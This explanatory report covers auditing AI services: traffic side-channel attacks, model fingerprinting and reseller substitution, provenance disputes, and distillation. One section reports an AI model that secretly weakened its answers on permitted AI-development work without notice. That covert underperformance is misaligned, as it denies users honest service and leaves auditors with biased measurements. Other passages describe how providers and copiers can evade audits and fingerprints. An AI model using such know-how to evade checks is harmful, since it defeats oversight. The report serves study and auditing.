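The sudden fall in precision from 100% to 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini shows that the projection is based on little data. Among 10,000 unrelated conversations and one on the topic, a classifier that catches half of its targets finds 0.5 on average. A precision of 10.5% then implies about 4.3 false alarms, or one in roughly 2,340 unrelated conversations. That is about a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions, so the researchers probably tested each classifier on a fifth of them, and a single false alarm probably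 caused the entire drop.

If so, 100% precision means no false alarms among about 2,340 questions. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 5,000, a test of that size would show no false alarms more often than not. But 10,000 real conversations would produce, on average, two false alarms and 0.5 correctly identified targets, a precision of 20%. Microsoft cautions that its precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data.

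The choice of questions also made the task easier. The researchers tested only one topic, money laundering, with single questions instead of long conversations, and the unrelated questions ranged from rainbows to job interviews. A classifier that can separate those from money laundering might still confuse money laundering with tax evasion. But a patient eavesdropper could do better than the experiment. In a larger trial on one model, the classifiers kept improving as the researchers gave them more data, and several suspicious conversations from the same person would be much stronger evidence than one. A false alarm also matters less to a secret police force than to a court, because the police can investigate further. The evidence shows a real leak on most of the models, but despite the 100% figures, it doesn't show that an eavesdropper could identify the topic with near-certainty.

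Other studies have found related leaks in timing alone. Carlini and Nasr exploited techniques that let a model produce predictable text faster, according to a paper abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. On open-source systems, they could identify a conversation's topic with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or work out the user's language.

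### Who acted, and how far the defences helped

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published their paper that November. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft, for the models it hosts on Azure, in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The paper doesn't name them, so users of those services could not learn from it that their provider had refused.

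The researchers measured three defences. Padding adds random text to each message to disguise its length. Batching holds back several tokens and sends them together. Decoy packets are fake messages that the provider mixes in with the real ones. All three reduced the classifiers' scores on GPT-4o mini, but only by a few points:

| Defence | Where the model ran | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
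| Random padding | Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens (simulated) | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Decoy packets (simulated) | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models in the batching simulation, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. But batching is not reliable in practice. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifier's projected precision on them was still 100% when it caught a fifth of the targets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time and leaked very little, but its text appeared in large chunks. Decoys keep the text flowing smoothly but double or triple the traffic. On xAI's Grok 3 mini, the score of a classifier that used only message sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1% when decoys were added.

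Microsoft considers that its padding has reduced the attack to a level that is "no longer a practical risk", despite a score of 92.9%. The original experiment offers some support for this view. GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4%, but the classifier's projected precision fell to 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the targets. A classifier can therefore score in the low nineties and still produce mostly false alarms. However, Microsoft was judging its own fix, and only against the classifiers its researchers tried. Padding also does not hide the pauses between messages. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that adjusting prompts and model settings reduces such leaks without eliminating them, and that disguising the traffic adds delay or uses more bandwidth.

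One advantage of padding over the restrictions that followed the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo is that auditors can still make all the same measurements, because customers receive the same words and data.

### Why users depend on the provider

Fahey and Gu's team measured only accounts they controlled. A customer who repeats their tests learns directly whether a service isolates its customers from one another. Customers who don't like the result can move to another provider or, on OpenRouter, use their own credentials. A provider can also watch for probing and close the accounts responsible.

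None of this works against an eavesdropper, who sends nothing to the service and so has no account to close and has agreed to no terms of use. Neither the user nor the provider can detect the listening. McDonald and Bar Or likewise recorded only their own conversations, but they modelled the threat of a stranger listening to someone else's. Publishing their study helps users only if providers change how they send answers.

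Users can partly protect themselves. Microsoft advises them to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a virtual private network (VPN), and choose services that have added protections or that send the whole answer at once. But the people most at risk may be the least able to follow this advice. Someone living under a government that monitors the national network has no trusted network to switch to, and using a VPN may itself attract attention.

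A company may also use traffic analysis to check what the AI agents on its own network are doing without reading every message. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 existing methods for this purpose on a collection of recorded agent traffic. The methods could infer some of what an agent was doing but often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary work. If providers disguise their traffic more thoroughly to protect users from eavesdroppers, this monitoring will probably become harder too.

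## Identifying which model is behind a service, and whether it was copied

Customers who reach a model through a gateway or reseller can't see which model they are using. Auditors use fingerprinting to check whether a service runs the model it advertises, and developers use it to check whether a rival built a model from theirs. Detecting a copy is harder because someone may have trained it further, in which case it may answer quite differently from the original, while two installations of the same model should answer alike.

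### Comparing two samples of answers

A company that sells access to a model can save money by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The customer then gets a slightly different model, often without being told. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a way to detect such changes from the answers alone. The auditor repeatedly sends the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the weights Meta publishes for Llama, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

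No single answer can settle this, because models choose their words partly at random. The test therefore checks whether answers resemble each other more within each sample than between the two. It counts the positions at which two answers match and calculates

difference = average agreement within the trusted sample + average agreement within the service's sample − 2 × average agreement between the samples

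Suppose the trusted copy completes a sentence with "a cold night" and "a cold day", while the service gives "one warm night" and "one warm day". Within each sample, the two answers match at two of their three words. Between the samples, the four possible pairs match at an average of half a word. The difference is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, whereas two samples from the same model would give about 0. To see how often chance produces a difference this large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the samples and recalculates many times. With only four answers, a third of the shuffles recreate the original split, so this example is too small to show that the models differ. Gao and colleagues collected 200 or 250 answers from each source.

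In simulations with a 5% false positive rate, the median detection rate across several kinds of alteration was 77.4%. In summer 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one company, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four and two of Groq's four.

A failed test shows that a service's answers differ from the original model's, but not why. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo did. Perplexity may have been serving a different model, but its answers were also less varied than the original's, which a changed setting could cause.

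Gao and colleagues did not notify any of the companies before publishing, including Together AI, which Liang had co-founded and which passed every test. Advance notice protects users when an outsider might exploit a flaw. But here the provider had altered the product, and a warning would have let it restore the original before anyone could confirm the finding.

### How a dishonest provider could pass

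Unlike Gao's team, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered a provider that actively tries to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they found that such a provider could escape by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantized version of a large Llama model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false positive rate. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those.

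Other methods that rely on text did no better. Cai's team trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals, but they were right only 49% to 52% of the time, about as often as guessing. Asking a model its name reveals the model family at best, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. Quantization often barely changes benchmark scores. It lowered Llama 3 70B's score on a test of general knowledge from 78.2% to 77.8%. Many customers would lose little from quantization, but it lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 20.4% to 15.2%.

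Log-probabilities can reveal even quantization, but only if the auditor has a copy of the model for comparison. This rules out closed models, and four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned no log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues list withholding information as one way a dishonest provider could defeat an audit. As an example, they cite providers restricting logit bias after researchers showed how to recover complete lists of scores. Providers had a good reason for that change, but it could also help a dishonest provider avoid detection.

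The most reliable remedy they found for model substitution is secure hardware, in which a protected part of the processor certifies which software and weights it is running. In their trial, it reduced the service's output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider also has to install the hardware, and a provider that substitutes models has no reason to install it.

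### Resellers that misstate their models

OpenAI, Google and other developers don't sell their models everywhere, so unofficial resellers offer access where the developers don't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used them in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. If a reseller substitutes another model, researchers who use that reseller report results for a model they never tested.

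The team checked eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool for identifying the model version behind an application. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, reported that it could tell 42 versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
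| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3 (0324) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |

In a trial on endpoints whose models the team knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. If LLMmap's 3% holds for real resellers, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so chance can't explain 11 flags.

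The names in the middle column are less certain. A reseller could profit by replacing GPT-4o mini with a small open model like Qwen2.5-7B, but it has no obvious reason to give GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5 mini. The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, is also suspicious. The two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and it is hard to believe that such a small model could do so well. LLMmap may have detected a real anomaly but matched it to the wrong model in its database. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that it does not show what the reseller intended.

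A service can pass the identity test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37%. The team suspects that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes an audit for this problem.

A reseller can also change models partway through a conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing another's conversation imitates its style, which hides the switch. When a DeepSeek model took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's detection score fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Some other tests, calibrated on fresh conversations, wrongly flagged long ones in which the model had not changed, in the worst case every time. Tian's alternative has the advertised model continue the same conversation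 several times and compares the reseller's reply with those continuations. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of cases with no substitution and caught 81% of substitutions after four replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) attempts to measure the share of requests that a reseller diverts to another model.

### Planted marks and traces of training

Building on someone else's open model is often legal, but the licence may set conditions. Meta, for instance, requires products that use Llama 3 to acknowledge it. To enforce such terms, a developer must show that a suspect model descends from its own.

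Similar answers are weak evidence that one model was derived from another. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 models and found the right parent for only five. *TokenPrint* (2026), another test based on outputs, ranked 33 candidates for each of five models with known parents. The true parent ranked first for one model and second, behind a close relative, for the other four.

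*One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models on a public marketplace, using a test whose false-match and missed-match rates were both 7.3%. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model, almost the same as the median distance between two samples of the same model (0.140). But an Nvidia model with documented Llama ancestry also appeared closer to Qwen, at 0.303, than to any version of Llama, because further training had overwritten its inherited behavior. The Palmyra match is much closer, though the study describes its findings as statistical, allows for innocent explanations and makes no claim about intent.

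Developers can make it easier to prove that a model descends from theirs by planting a mark before release. They might train their model to answer a secret input with a secret response that an unrelated model would almost never give. *KinGuard* (2026) instead trains the model on a special set of texts and later tests whether a suspect model has learned them. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a mark that survived every fine-tuning test, while two earlier kinds survived at most 40% of the time. But developers have to alter the model before release to add a mark, so marks can't protect models already in circulation.

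Features that arise in training need no such preparation. But it is hard to work out how often unrelated models share them, because many developers use similar designs and train on much the same web pages.

### The order of the training data as evidence

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, solved this problem for developers who keep a record of their training. A palimpsest is a parchment that has been scraped clean and reused but still shows traces of the older writing. Language models similarly retain texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early in training.

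Developers normally shuffle their training data. Suppose Alice has done so and suspects that Bob built his model from hers. She measures the probability that Bob's model gives to each of her training texts, then calculates the rank correlation, *ρ*, between those probabilities and the texts' positions in her training order. If Bob trained his model independently, any correlation would be due to chance, even if he used the same texts, because Alice's computer chose their order at random.

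The correlation is tiny even for real descendants, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so Alice needs many texts. With *n* texts, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√*n*. That is 0.01 for 10,000 texts, so a true correlation of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With a million texts, chance correlations shrink to around 0.001, and a correlation of 0.01 would have a *p*-value below 10⁻²³.

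Alice sets the false positive rate by choosing the *p*-value at which she will accuse Bob. The team tried the test on 41 models that others had fine-tuned from the open models Pythia and OLMo. All but six had *p*-values of 10⁻⁸ or less, so a developer who used that very strict threshold would have missed about 15% of the descendants. Three of the models with the weakest evidence had become much worse at predicting text than their parents. Heavy retraining may therefore hide a copy's origin but also make the copy worse. These were ordinary fine-tunes, though, so they don't show what a determined copier could do.

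The test works best with log-probabilities, but it also produced low *p*-values when the log-probabilities were estimated from a service's answers. It also unexpectedly showed that one widely used Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on a different version of its training data than its documentation stated (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰).

### Two public accusations of copying

Accusations of copying now come from senior government officials, as in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model* (2026). Two earlier disputes were about open models, whose weights anyone could examine.

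On July 4, 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights varied in four parts of each layer and compared the two models' patterns across layers. The correlation between them averaged 0.927, whereas most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the accusers also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's code.

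Huawei's research laboratory replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The laboratory said the team had used open-source code under the usual rules, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the copyright notice, since code can be reused without reusing weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub.

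The correlation justified further investigation but not a conclusion. Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models in their broadest analysis, too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. Huawei's training records would be much better evidence.

Training records did settle a similar dispute in South Korea. On January 1, 2026, the head of the start-up Sionic AI claimed that its competitor Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required companies to train their models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the claim was based on a 96.8% similarity between certain weights. The next day, Upstage showed its training logs and saved versions of the model to about 70 people from industry and government,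 according to Digital Today. The head of Sionic AI apologised.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the mistake. The company had used cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers of similar size, and the weights it compared are mostly positive in many models. For example, the lists 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but this falls to −0.5 if we first subtract each list's average. Comparing other pairs of models beforehand would have revealed the problem.

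*modelDNA* (2026), a tool that uses a model's weights to trace its descent from other models, treats false accusations as a defamation risk. Its developers won't release a version that flags any of the unrelated models in their automated tests.

### What identification gives an attacker

An attacker who knows which model an application runs can prepare attacks on that model's known weaknesses. Pasquini and colleagues explain that the attacker can download an open model and practise in private, or practise on a closed one through the developer's API, where the application's owner won't notice the attempts. They still released LLMmap because they believed defenders would benefit more.

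They also ran it only on applications they controlled, and asked others to get the owner's explicit permission before using it. That rule makes sense when a company keeps its choice of model confidential, but it would have ruined the audit of resellers. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the official providers and to researchers whose papers were affected, but deliberately did not contact the resellers, who might have changed their services in response.

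The risk also differs between the two cases. A reseller has already named the model it claims to offer, so confirming the name gives an attacker nothing new, and identifying the model exposes a secret only if the reseller lied. A company that has never named its model loses some protection when an outsider identifies it, though perhaps not much, since an attacker could try attacks designed for several popular models.

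### Whether detection methods should be secret

Someone who copies a model can learn from a published test for copying what to remove. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) shows how a dishonest company hosting someone else's model could defeat ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested fingerprints against ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the schemes work against a copier who is trying to avoid detection.

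Keeping the test secret would make evasion harder, but it would also prevent a court from telling a sound accusation from a mistaken or dishonest one. *SELF* (2025) shows how an accuser could cheat. The researchers chose inputs that made an existing test show a strong resemblance between two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B. An accuser who revealed only the final score could hide that choice. Sionic AI's error was easier to find because the company had said which weights it compared.

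A secret test may be good enough for a developer deciding whether to investigate, but a public accusation should rest on a test that others can repeat. For planted marks, the developer could publish the method, keep only the inputs secret, and leave a sealed copy of them with a third party before the suspect model appears. The third party could then confirm that the developer had not picked the inputs afterwards, and could try them on unrelated models to count false alarms. Revealing an input in court would make it unusable in later cases, so the developer would need several. This still fails if a copier can disable the mark without knowing the inputs.

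Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test to work without secrecy. They suggest that developers unwilling to publish all their training data disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can repeat the test on that part. A company worried about copyright claims may be unwilling to disclose even this.

Auditors of services have an easier choice, because model equality testing works with almost any set of questions. They can publish the method, write new questions for each audit and release them afterwards for others to check. The provider then can't recognise the questions, but it can still avoid detection by sending only a small, random share of requests to a different model.

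## Claude, distillation and the safeguards that affected researchers

In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities on a very large scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Its efforts to stop them also changed what honest researchers could learn from its models. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user. Two days later, it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

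### How one model learns from another

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for large AI developers, calls the original model the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". The student's developer gives the teacher many tasks and saves its answers. It then trains the student to predict those answers token by token, as it would train a model on any other text.

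Developers who own the teacher can use more than the text. For each token, they can train the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities, by making this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

Here *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's. If the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the student can learn all three numbers from a single example. A rival who sees only text learns which token the teacher picked, and needs many more answers to estimate the probabilities. The number of answers therefore matters, and the Frontier Model Forum lists it, along with computing power, among the factors that determine how capable the student becomes.

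Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, which AI companies routinely apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Problems arise when the teacher model belongs to someone else. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission. That definition does not cover a researcher who openly trains one small student model to study it, though doing so may still violate the company's terms of service.

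### Why a copier and a safety researcher want the same text

The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model very little about how to solve the next one, whereas the reasoning trace contains the steps. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on complete reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. Xu Chao reported these results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI found the same pattern with coding and defensive security tasks, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

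Showing only summaries therefore makes copying less effective, since the second student failed on 28.2% of the problems and the first on 19.6%. But a student that solves more than 70% of them is still useful, so hiding the exact trace doesn't prevent copying.

Safety researchers want the reasoning trace because the final answer may not show what led to it. OpenAI uses reasoning traces in its own monitoring to help identify agent behaviour that may be unsafe or contrary to what the user intended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an app studio that used Claude to run thousands of fake profiles on dating apps. Some of the people who chatted with these profiles disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm but its reply stayed in character, so anyone who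 had only the chat messages would have missed this.

O'Shei concedes that a trace is an incomplete and not fully reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but argues that it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that users pay for its tokens. When a provider hides traces to prevent copying, outside testers also lose access to them, and only the provider can still check whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour.

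### The accusations of February and September

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic reported further activity by the same three companies and also named Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. All the figures are minimums.

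| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
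| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

The periods are too different to rank the campaigns by size. If Moonshot's campaign ran for the whole three months, it averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day, while DeepSeek's averaged about 860,000. The September figures add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, but some of that increase may be due to better detection.

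Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other details attached to the requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

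Neither report includes a reply from the accused companies, and both give totals, descriptions and examples instead of the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports US restrictions on selling them advanced chips, which it says the campaigns make more necessary. None of this makes the accusations false, and a provider is better placed than anyone to notice thousands of accounts acting together. Anthropic's claim that the rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to support from the same evidence. Anthropic can count the answers Claude gave, but the reports don't measure how much worse the rivals' models would have been without them.

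According to the September report, some of the exchanges were requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own users, which the companies secretly forwarded to Claude, returning its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Like the customers of a reseller that swaps models, these users got answers from a different model than they expected. Their data was also at risk because it went to a company they had never dealt with. Anthropic says the requests included surveillance footage and working passwords. Investigating distillation evidently involves looking at what customers send, which matters to any auditor who tests a model with confidential material.

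SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. Researchers who use unofficial resellers therefore risk having their test questions and the answers end up in someone's training data, as well as getting the wrong model.

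### Whether distillation is theft

US companies and their allies describe distillation in the language of crime and war. Anthropic calls the campaigns "attacks", and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats them as a national security threat. The security argument is that distillation lets Chinese developers make up for the computing power that export controls deny them, and that a student model may acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards built around the teacher. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

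That argument is about danger and doesn't establish that anyone stole anything. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law if the facts are as the AI companies describe them. One recent lawsuit claimed that tricking a model into breaking its rules was theft of trade secrets. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the case settled before a court could decide. It is hard to call a model's ordinary answers secret, because the provider sells them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning might be easier to defend as a secret, since the provider takes steps to conceal it.

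Distillation often breaks the provider's terms of service, but LawAI objects that calling every such breach "theft" would leave the term without limits. Auditors' work may break the same terms. The institute considers false identities and other ways around access limits the more serious legal issue, because they could support a civil or criminal claim under computer fraud law. Drawing the line there would make sense for research, because it would distinguish between a university team testing a model under its own name and an operator of 24,000 fake accounts, even if both asked some of the same questions. Congress is considering a bill that would draw the line differently, by defining a model extraction attack.

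Anthropic's position is also awkward because AI companies, including Anthropic, have defended training on other people's books without permission as fair use. The cases differ, since the companies did not use stolen credit cards to evade terms under which writers sold access to their books. But both would be wrong under a general principle that nobody may train a model on another's work without consent.

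### The answers that Fable 5 weakened without notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Some of its safeguards were visible. If a request seemed dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that these safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

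Under another safeguard, Fable 5 would still answer certain requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its abilities and risks, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage the next day. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it ran ("steering vectors"), and a small amount of extra training.

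Reports differed on which requests would trigger this. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, described the targets as researchers using the model to create competing AI models. The original system card defined the affected requests by their subject, as those "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models. Its examples were systems for the first and largest stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. The card mentioned competing models in its justification, which was partly that Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop them.

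A classifier has access only to the request, not to the user's commercial plans. On the card's wording, a university group studying how large-scale training works could therefore have received weakened answers even if it had no product in mind. The card listed distillation attempts separately, with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among the subjects with visible safeguards. Someone suspected of distillation would therefore have known that Anthropic had intervened, while an engineer asking about training infrastructure would not.

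Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If 10,000 organisations each sent 100 requests, the safeguard would affect 300 of the million requests. If those 300 all came from fewer than ten organisations, each would have over 30 of its 100 answers weakened, on average. AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower the share of their answers affected, but that share would still be far above 0.03%.

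### What a hidden change does to a test

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *Anthropic 发布 Fable 5 和 Mythos 5 模型，被指采用隐蔽安全政策引发透明度与竞争争议* (2026), objected that engineers, researchers and business customers could not tell why an answer was poor. It also argued that the restricted subjects were the ones Anthropic's competitors most needed, so outsiders could not distinguish a safety measure from a commercial one.

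The hidden change would distort an auditor's measurements. Suppose a tester gives 200 AI engineering tasks to Fable 5, and the unaltered model would succeed at 60% of them. The safeguard acts on 50 of the tasks and cuts the success rate on those to 30%. The tester would count 90 successes on the other 150 tasks and 15 on these, a rate of 52.5%, and would report that the model was less capable than it is. Repeating the test would not help, because repetition reduces random error but not a consistent bias. Nor could the tester use model equality testing, which compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy, because nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Fable 5.

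The error would also be an underestimate, which is the least helpful kind. Anthropic justified the safeguard by citing recent models' ability to speed up their own development. Outsiders trying to measure how far that ability had progressed would have been testing a version that the company had deliberately made worse at it.

On June 11, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology and explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time because it has to be robust to users probing it. An invisible one can be narrower, and the company had chosen it to release the model quickly with few false positives. It now called this "the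 wrong tradeoff".

The explanation is plausible, but the difficulty behind it remains. A copier who sees a notice knows to rephrase the request, and an auditor who sees it knows which results to set aside. Anthropic can't send it to only one of them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version described the original safeguard, and Anthropic rewrote the main description to refer to the visible one. Anyone who wants the exact wording that caused the dispute now has to find it in other people's quotations.

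With visible fallback, the tester in the example could discard the 50 affected tasks and correctly report 60% on the rest. She still couldn't measure Fable 5 on those 50, because Opus 4.8 would be answering them. Only testers with special access can measure Fable 5 on such tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that findings by researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, were consistent with the company's own low estimate of risk in this area. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

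The safeguard probably did little direct damage, because it was in place only briefly and affected a small share of traffic. The lasting difficulty is that auditors learned of it from Anthropic's disclosure and might never have found it by testing the model alone. If another company used a similar safeguard without publishing a system card, its customers might conclude that the model was bad at the subject.

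### The October defences

In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces. The newsletter weijinresearch reports that the findings covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

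Xu describes three layers of defence. Anthropic restricts how customers can reuse a hidden reasoning trace, runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract one, and penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

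Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. If some distillers evaded its classifiers, their traffic would disappear from the statistics and the defences would look better than they are. The range is also wide, since ten times as much data gets out after a 90% fall as after a 99% fall. Even after a 99% fall, a campaign on the scale of Alibaba's would yield as much data as 1.5 million exchanges did before, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. In its September report, the company said distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

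Distillers can also switch models. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic has since urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences. If they do, auditors will face the same restrictions at every major provider.

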